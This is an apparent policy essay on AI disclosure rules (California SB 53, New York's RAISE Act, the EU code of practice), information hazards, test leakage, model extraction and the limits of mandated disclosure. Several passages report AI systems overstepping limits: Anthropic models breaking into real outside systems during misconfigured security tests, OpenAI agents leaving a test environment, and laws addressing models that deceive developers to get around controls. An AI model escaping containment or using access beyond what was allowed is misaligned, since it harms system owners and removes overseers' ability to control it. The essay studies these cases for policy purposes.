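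Shevlane and Dafoe's argument covers papers, code and trained models, all of which give an attacker more to work with than a summary of test results. It also leaves out the wider benefits of openness. But one part applies directly to disclosure laws. Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which is the question lawmakers have to answer when they write a reporting rule.

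### What California, New York and the EU require

California, New York and the EU divide information between the public and the authorities in different ways. Their rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI).

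| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of the framework and of each Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the developer may leave out | What it must withhold to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | What would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
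| Confidential filings | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, though the regulator must agree to any other schedule | The full Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
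| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, but the wording differs slightly. New York requires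 the framework to explain "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

The larger difference is between the states and the EU. When a developer removes a passage from a public report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, but it does not have to send the original to anyone. The EU's AI Office receives the complete report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

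California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. The EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them begins on 2 August 2026.

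The state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI rules for three years. Senate negotiators want a federal power to block unsafe models, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that their draft would also override state laws.

### Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them

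If a developer finds that its model gives expert-level help with a dangerous task, SB 53 requires the developer to summarise the assessment and its result when it releases the model. Even without instructions, that summary can be an idea hazard or an attention hazard, though not a data hazard.

How much an attacker learns from a report depends largely on whether and how the developer released the model. If anyone can use the model without restrictions, an attacker could discover the ability by trying it, and the report only saves time. If the model has safeguards, the attacker learns that getting past them may be worth the effort. If the developer withheld the model, the attacker can't use it, but attackers and rival developers learn that such a system is possible. Standardised reports add another risk, because they let an attacker compare models and choose one with strong abilities and weak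 protection. The same comparison also helps defenders, such as a hospital or a software company deciding which threats to prepare for.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information in a model's output if people can find substantially the same information elsewhere. This makes sense if the main worry is that a model will give people new information, but it makes less sense for attention hazards, because a model can also help attackers by picking out the most useful of a thousand public facts.

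Descriptions of safeguards are risky for a different reason. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that people can use defensive knowledge to improve an attack, for example by using a detector's design to evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington saw something close to this with Grover, a model they built to generate fake news for study. When they filtered Grover's articles with their detector, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

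A common reply is that a safeguard that works only while nobody understands it is a poor one. This is a good reply when the developer can fix the weakness quickly, because outsiders who find flaws are then helping the developer, but it is less convincing when a fix would take months. Either way, a public report can disclose that a developer filters dangerous requests and how often independent testers got past the filter, without describing how they did it. All three sets of rules allow this omission.

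These laws also add less to the hazard than they might seem to. When Anthropic, one of the companies they cover, adopted its SB 53 compliance framework, it said that it and other laboratories had already been publishing similar reports voluntarily. SB 53 accepts such a report if it contains the required information. The extra risk and the extra benefit therefore both come mostly from developers who would otherwise have published less.

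### Test questions that enter training data

Developers train models on text collected from the internet. If someone publishes a test there, a later model may learn the answers, and its score will no longer show what it can do. Let *t* be the share of new questions the model would get right, *l* the share of the test that has leaked into its training data, and *m* the share of leaked questions it gets right. Its score is then

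*t* × (1 − *l*) + *m* × *l*.

If 30% of a test's questions have leaked, a model that correctly answers 40% of new questions and 90% of leaked ones will score 55%. A leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, but it can lead to the worse mistake of making the model look safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documents a leak of this kind. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. BIG-bench's creators had foreseen the problem and put a unique string, known as a canary, in its files so that developers could find them and remove them from training data. Evidently a canary works only if someone searches for it and every copy of the files keeps it.

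Published safety research can also leak into training data and affect a model's behavior as well as its test scores. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that an early version of the model sometimes treated details from a fictional experiment as facts about its own training. Anthropic traced this to transcripts that researchers had published with a safety paper.

This hazard is real, but disclosure laws contribute only a little to it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of assessments, and the EU code requires a high-level public description, so a developer can comply without publishing any test questions. Most leaks come from researchers who share their materials so that others can repeat the work. They can limit the damage by publishing the method and some sample questions while keeping the rest private, but outsiders then have to trust that the private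 questions are sound.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

An explanation of an automated decision can reveal the model that made the decision. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), by Smitha Milli, Ludwig Schmidt and two colleagues, showed this for explanations based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly.

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each of *d* inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An outsider who sees only the final scores needs *d* well-chosen examples to work out all the weights, or 1,000 examples for a model with 1,000 inputs. But the gradient of such a model is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals them all. Milli and colleagues proved that for a simple kind of neural network, the number of explanations an outsider needs doesn't grow with the number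 of inputs. In their experiments, reconstructing a model from explanations took far fewer queries than reconstructing it from predictions alone.

Frontier models are much larger, and no published work describes rebuilding a whole one this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported extracting one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using numerical details that the public interface returned with its answers. OpenAI has hidden its models' full written reasoning from users since 2024. It has cited competitive advantage as one reason, because rivals can train their own systems on such text.

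Reconstructing a model mainly threatens the developer's trade secrets. It becomes a safety problem if the copy has the original's abilities but not its safeguards. The state laws do not require developers to publish gradients, weights or anything else that would make reconstruction much easier. The EU code comes closer because it requires developers to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, but they only have to show it to the AI Office on request. Explanations given to individual applicants and borrowers are a more realistic concern. A lender can reduce the risk by giving the few main reasons for a decision in words, without exact numbers.

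### The incentive not to look

A developer can report only the problems it finds. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a seller of ordinary products may choose not to test them if it must publish the results.

Suppose a test costs *k* and finds a serious problem with probability *p*. Finding the problem early is worth *b* to the developer, but disclosing it costs *d* in lost sales, lawsuits and official attention. A developer that cares only about money will run the test if

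*p* × (*b* − *d*) > *k*.

If the test costs $1 million, has a 20% chance of finding a problem, and early discovery is worth $10 million, the developer can expect to gain $2 million and will test. If disclosing the problem would cost $6 million, the expected gain falls to $800,000, which is less than the cost of the test. The developer then won't test, and both it and the public will know less than they would have without the rule. If a penalty meant that a developer that missed a problem by not testing could expect to lose a further $2 million, the expected gain from testing would rise to $1.2 million, and the developer would test again.

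The state laws provide only part of that penalty. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. In New York, failure to comply can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the developer writes the framework, so it can promise fewer tests. If it weakens the framework later, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has avoided testing may sincerely believe its model is safe, but it could struggle to persuade a court that the belief was reasonable.

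The EU code deals with the incentive more directly by requiring developers to evaluate their models. A developer that uses no independent outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report, and the AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had left a test environment and entered other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December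 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

The reports don't support the conclusion that the Commission is punishing honesty. The break-ins would warrant an investigation however the Commission had learned of them, and the owners of the systems might have exposed a company that kept quiet. There is also no evidence that either company has tested less, though a plan reported on 4 December could hardly have had a measurable effect yet. To find one, researchers would need to compare how many tests developers run before and after the plan, including those they don't publish.

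Still, other developers will notice what happens to the two that came forward, and they may have some choice about whether to do the same. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident requires death, injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and a break-in that injures nobody seems to fall outside the definition. The EU code is broader and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

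Aviation offers one way to protect the incentive to look for incidents. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. New York's arrangement is nearly the opposite. The office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue. That may be right for recklessness, but it gives a developer little reason to report a near miss voluntarily. A rule that reduced penalties for incidents a developer reported promptly, and increased them for incidents it hid or chose not to look for, would keep more of the benefits of both arrangements.

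### Why outsiders want the details

The case for publishing more begins with the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are weaker if the reports are too vague for an expert to find mistakes in them.

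Defenders sometimes need specifics too. A company can't fix its software if it knows only that a model has found "vulnerabilities". Shevlane and Dafoe accept this, and note that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account for the ethics and safety of their projects. But defenders don't always need the same details as attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A program's maintainers need to know about its flaw, while the public needs to know only that the model can find such flaws and how the developer has responded.

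A power to redact can also protect a developer from embarrassment. A developer could cite "public safety" to remove a passage that would help a terrorist or one that reveals a careless test, and a reader can't tell which. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York legislators considered a stronger check, a requirement for third-party audits, but dropped it from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

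Redactions can even create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The state laws require developers to describe the character of each redaction, and a gap marked "public safety" in a chapter on one kind of weapon suggests that the tests found something. A developer can keep readers from learning anything from the gap by deciding in advance which details to leave out of every report, whether or not the results are alarming.

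Secrecy also delays the correction of mistakes. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records law. From January 2028, New York's office will give the governor and legislative leaders an annual summary of the reports in anonymous, aggregated form. If a developer makes a serious mistake in January 2027, its competitors could repeat it for a year before even a summary appears. The office may share reports with other government bodies sooner, but the law sets out no similar way to share them with other developers.

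### Tiered access, delay and outside review

Giving different recipients different versions removes much of the conflict. The EU code is the clearest working example of this tiered access, with a full report for the AI Office and a summary for the public. It addresses the complaint about embarrassment better than the state laws do, because an official can compare the two versions. It works only if the office has enough expert staff to read the reports and can keep them secure, since a collection of unredacted reports from every major developer would be a valuable target for spies. Independent researchers still see only the summary, although they may be the people most likely to spot an error. Giving vetted researchers some of the withheld material would help, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

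Delaying publication makes sense when information is dangerous only until someone fixes the problem. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their method before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. A short delay was enough because two companies could fix the problem centrally.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers often wait about a month before disclosing a flaw. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile. Their success shows that OpenAI could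 not keep the technology from capable people for long, though less capable people may still have had to wait. Delay is most useful when someone can use the time to fix a specific problem, but defenders had no quick way to stop readers from trusting fluent text.

Outside review of redactions would address the weakest part of the state laws. American courts already do something similar for government secrets. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can privately examine records that an agency has withheld and decide whether its reasons are valid. A reviewer of AI reports would not have to read everything. If she checks a random share *r* of a developer's redactions, and *m* of them are improper, the chance that she finds at least one is about

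1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

Checking one in five redactions would give her a 67% chance of catching a developer that had made five improper redactions. That would deter developers if the penalty were large enough, and no dangerous passage would have to become public.

Both states require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so the material for such checks already exists. New York's new office can make rules, and MultiState reports that the office may consider further publication requirements. It is less clear whether its rulemaking power covers routine inspection of redactions. The office could at least ask developers to count their redactions and give the reason for each, which would show whether one company was citing public safety far more often than its competitors.

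## Audits and explanations meant to help overseers

Overseers still have to find an AI system's faults after they receive information about it, whether they are officials with a complete report, loan officers who can see how a scoring model works, or city inspectors reading a company's audit. Disclosure usually helps them, but detail can hide a fault as well as reveal it. A company that has warned about a problem may also feel less obliged to fix it. Some rules result in documents that satisfy the law even though nobody has properly checked the system.

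### A visible model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works, in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. One group worked alone, and the others had help from a statistical model that used either two features of each apartment or eight. Some of those with a model saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Showing the formula did not change the predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from what they saw.

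The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. This worked well for ordinary apartments but badly for an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

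In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them the formula did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who estimated first were more likely to notice it. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference.

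The visible formula did have advantages. People who saw the two-feature version were best at predicting the model's output. The researchers also used the formula to design the odd apartments, because they could see that it gave bathrooms too much weight. Someone with a week to examine a model may therefore find a flaw that a person handling one case after another will miss, even with the same information. An alert about unusual cases may help the second person more than the formula would.

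The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the model was simple. Professionals might cope better with the detail, though they would often face much more of it.

### When explanations make checking easier

Later experiments tested explanations of individual answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations also increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

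Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies with 731 people, participants solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made it much easier to check the AI's answer than to solve the maze alone. They made little difference on easy mazes, which people could check without help.

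This fits a simple account of when people check. If a share *e* of the system's answers are wrong, missing an error costs the reviewer *L*, and checking one answer costs her *c*, checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of an AI's answers are wrong and each error a reviewer misses causes her 30 minutes of extra work. She then has reason to spend up to 36 seconds checking each answer. An explanation that takes two minutes to read won't help her, but one that points to the relevant line in a document might. She won't factor in the harm to a rejected borrower unless her employer makes it her concern, so an employer that wants careful review may have to reward it as well as supply explanations.

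### Disclosure as moral licence

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who gained if their clients made a particular mistake. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not.

According to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 80 of the 147 students estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others examined the jars closely and gave advice. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators saw a note about it in large type below the advice.

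| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which advice exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Estimators departed from that advice by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, and the increase was not statistically significant. They made larger errors and earned less.

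People tended to undervalue the jars, which made them an awkward test. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the inflated advice brought the average estimate almost exactly to that figure, although individual estimates were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, a task they were better at. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested $236,137 when their conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

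Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect clients to discount what they say. They may also feel that disclosure gives them moral licence, since the client has been warned and can look after herself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the evidence for exaggeration as mixed, because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained, fearing that clients would dismiss obviously inflated advice. The evidence for licensing was stronger. People judged it less unethical to mislead a client who had received a disclosure.

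Disclosure can put pressure on the client too. In another experiment, advisers received a prize if the client chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of clients who did not know about the conflict of interest took it, compared with 81% of those who did. The informed clients trusted the advice less, but they were uncomfortable refusing it because they might seem to be accusing the adviser of dishonesty. They resisted better when they could decide in private, when they had time to think, or when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict. A hospital buying diagnostic software could therefore have its staff discuss the vendor's disclosures without the vendor present.

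### When advisers can be caught

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found this effect when advisers had reputations to protect and clients learned how good the advice had been. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found it when clients could punish bad advice, and Sunita Sah found it when the professional norm was to put clients first.

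Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range could only be a lie, and the feedback often exposed the lie. A doctor who recommends a drug made by a company that pays her may sincerely believe in it, and a bad outcome won't prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction seems sound. It also suggests that disclosure is likely to help when someone can check the advice and penalize the adviser for bad advice.

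Competition may also help. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to consider. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether an AI notice gives the people who build or run the system this kind of licence. The chatbot experiments could not have detected this effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, for example, the bot had the same instructions whether or not people saw a notice. The people running a real campaign that had to display an intent notice could tell their bot to push harder. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking marketing staff to write instructions for a sales bot and telling only half of them that customers would see a warning.

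Until someone does this, moral licence remains a plausible but unproven risk of AI disclosure. If it exists, it should be weaker for statements that outsiders can check, such as a test score that an auditor can reproduce, than for vague ones, such as a warning that a system "may make mistakes".

### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates.

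The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Its main result is the impact ratio,

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. For tools that give scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one can still comply.

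*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Some employers had put the documents in a website footer or among other legal notices, and the students often confused them with diversity reports and privacy policies. The students could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

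The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The figures therefore do not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and work experience 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, the law no longer applies, though the software is the same and candidates would hardly notice the change.

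Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders cannot see the weights. A missing audit may mean the employer uses no such software, has decided its software is not covered, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot work out how many break the law because they don't know how many it covers.

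### What the posted audits leave out

The audits that employers posted looked reassuring. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it.

Those clients may have had a sound financial reason. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the people suing. An AI developer has a similar incentive to avoid tests whose results it would have to report, but an employer can see the audit result before deciding whether to disclose it. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

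For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 they found covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city kept no central list, and employers often erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

Many audits also lacked data on some applicants' sex or ethnicity, which can change the result. In an invented example, a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 500 applicants did not state their sex. They include 250 men, of whom 125 advance, and 250 women, of whom 25 advance. When they are counted, the tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below four-fifths.

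In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

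The comparison suggests that much of the fault lay in how the city read the documents, since the state's auditors learned much more from the same pages. DLA Piper reports that city staff had neither used the department's own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement by the department under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. Better enforcement should expose bad audits, but employers that have wrongly decided they don't need an audit will be harder to identify unless inspectors can examine how they make hiring decisions.

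### Training-data summaries

Similar problems affect rules that require AI developers to describe the data they used to train their models. The EU requires a public summary from providers of general-purpose models, and a California law, AB 2013, requires one from developers of generative AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps between what such rules are meant to achieve and what they do achieve.

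The specification gap is the difference between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 makes developers state whether their training data include copyrighted material, but a novelist who wants to know whether her novel is included would need a way to search the data. Someone who wants to know whether the data represent the population would need a large random sample or the full dataset. Even that would not show whether the model is fair, because developers can correct for unbalanced data during training or introduce new biases.

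AB 2013 requires more than anyone checks, since it names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format. California's attorney general can probably enforce it under a general law on unfair competition, but the penalties of up to $2,500 per violation are a tiny fraction of the fines possible under the EU's AI Act. Developers who honestly disclose that their data include copyrighted books may also invite a lawsuit.

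Supporters of these summaries often compare them to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point out that American authorities have checked those labels poorly. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling. An AI developer's summary is harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice, but nobody can reliably work out a model's full training data from its answers.

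The impact gap is the gap between disclosure and any useful change in what developers do or what the public understands. Disclosure rules can also make things worse, as one did in food labelling. From January 2023, American law required manufacturers to label sesame as a major allergen. Some bakeries found it hard to keep traces of sesame out of their products, so they added a little sesame flour and listed it as an ingredient. This complied with the law but left people with sesame allergies with fewer kinds of bread they could safely eat.

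A developer could respond to AB 2013 in much the same way. It has to say whether its data include personal information, and the easiest safe answer is yes, which is true of almost any large collection of web text. After giving that answer, the developer gets no further credit under the rule for removing people's addresses and medical details. It would have more reason to remove them if the rule required it to report what it had removed and how it had tested the result.

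### Human review on paper

The EU exempts AI-written text from its labelling rule if a human has reviewed it. The exception has a good purpose, because a careful editor protects readers better than a label does. But labels reduce publishers' credibility, as happened in the British experiment with an article on basic income, so publishers have a reason to claim the exception with as little review as possible.

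An editor who approves 200 articles in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. In that time she can correct the spelling and notice an absurd headline, but she can hardly check a quotation. The reader sees an unlabelled article and can't tell whether anyone examined it properly. If many publishers work like this, the exception removes the label from the text that most needs one.

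The European Commission's guidelines keep the requirement of editorial responsibility as well as review, so a named person or company has to answer for an article if it is false or defamatory. Records can also help. The first draft of the EU's labelling code, from December 2025, included a request that publishers using the exception document who was responsible and when they had reviewed and approved the text.

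These safeguards make it easier to find out who approved a bad article. They are less good at showing whether that person gave it any thought, because someone can sign and date a record in seconds. A publisher could test how well its editors review drafts by secretly inserting known errors into some of them and counting how many the editors catch before publication. A regulator could ask for the result, and a catch rate of 10% would suggest that the editors were not meaningfully reviewing the drafts.

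### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that failures like these are normal. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they examine disclosure rules for loans, medical treatment, online contracts and much else. They conclude that such rules rarely achieve their aims and that lawmakers should mostly stop writing them.

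Part of their argument is that disclosure works only if many steps go right, from the lawmaker's choice of information to the recipient's use of it. Each notice also takes attention away from the others, yet lawmakers consider only one rule at a time. They think simpler notices don't solve this, because a short notice doesn't make a complicated choice simple. They also think disclosure survives because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can displace a rule that would have worked better.

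Local Law 144 fits this description rather well. It relied on job seekers to find a statistical table, interpret it and perhaps give up a job because of it. Wright and colleagues found that none of the published audits included enough explanation to guide that choice. But the argument is weaker against reports to regulators, who are paid to read them and can ask questions. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed New York's audits, they found the problems.

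Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already given a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compares 18 disclosure policies. They agree that many fail, but they think the ones that work provide information that fits into decisions people already make, when and where they make them. Disclosers must then notice the change in people's choices and have a reason to improve. Loewenstein and colleagues summarise this research as showing that the benefits of disclosure, when there are any, come more often from changes in disclosers' behaviour than in recipients'. So a notice that most people ignore can still be useful if a few customers, journalists or competitors react to it.

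Their best-known example is restaurant hygiene. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade they received at their latest inspection by the entrance. Diners could read it at a glance while choosing where to eat, and go elsewhere if they disliked it. A public inspector awarded the grade, so restaurants could not choose a friendly auditor or decide that the rule did not apply to them. They could also earn a better grade by cleaning. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%.

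The finding on illness did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, which made the later figures look low by comparison. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner or helped diners choose, but there is no longer good evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

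Hygiene grades remain a useful model for designing notices, but New York's hiring law lacks most of their features. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, decides whether the law applies, and posts a table that applicants have to hunt for. Many applicants also can't turn down a job as easily as a diner can turn down a restaurant. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository and a standard format, which would at least let journalists and regulators compare employers. The city could also recalculate a random sample of the ratios from the employers' data.

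That would take inspectors' time, and Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosures can draw staff away from investigating worse practices. An inspector who spends a week establishing that an employer's table is in the wrong format has less time to find out whether the employer's software rejects qualified women.
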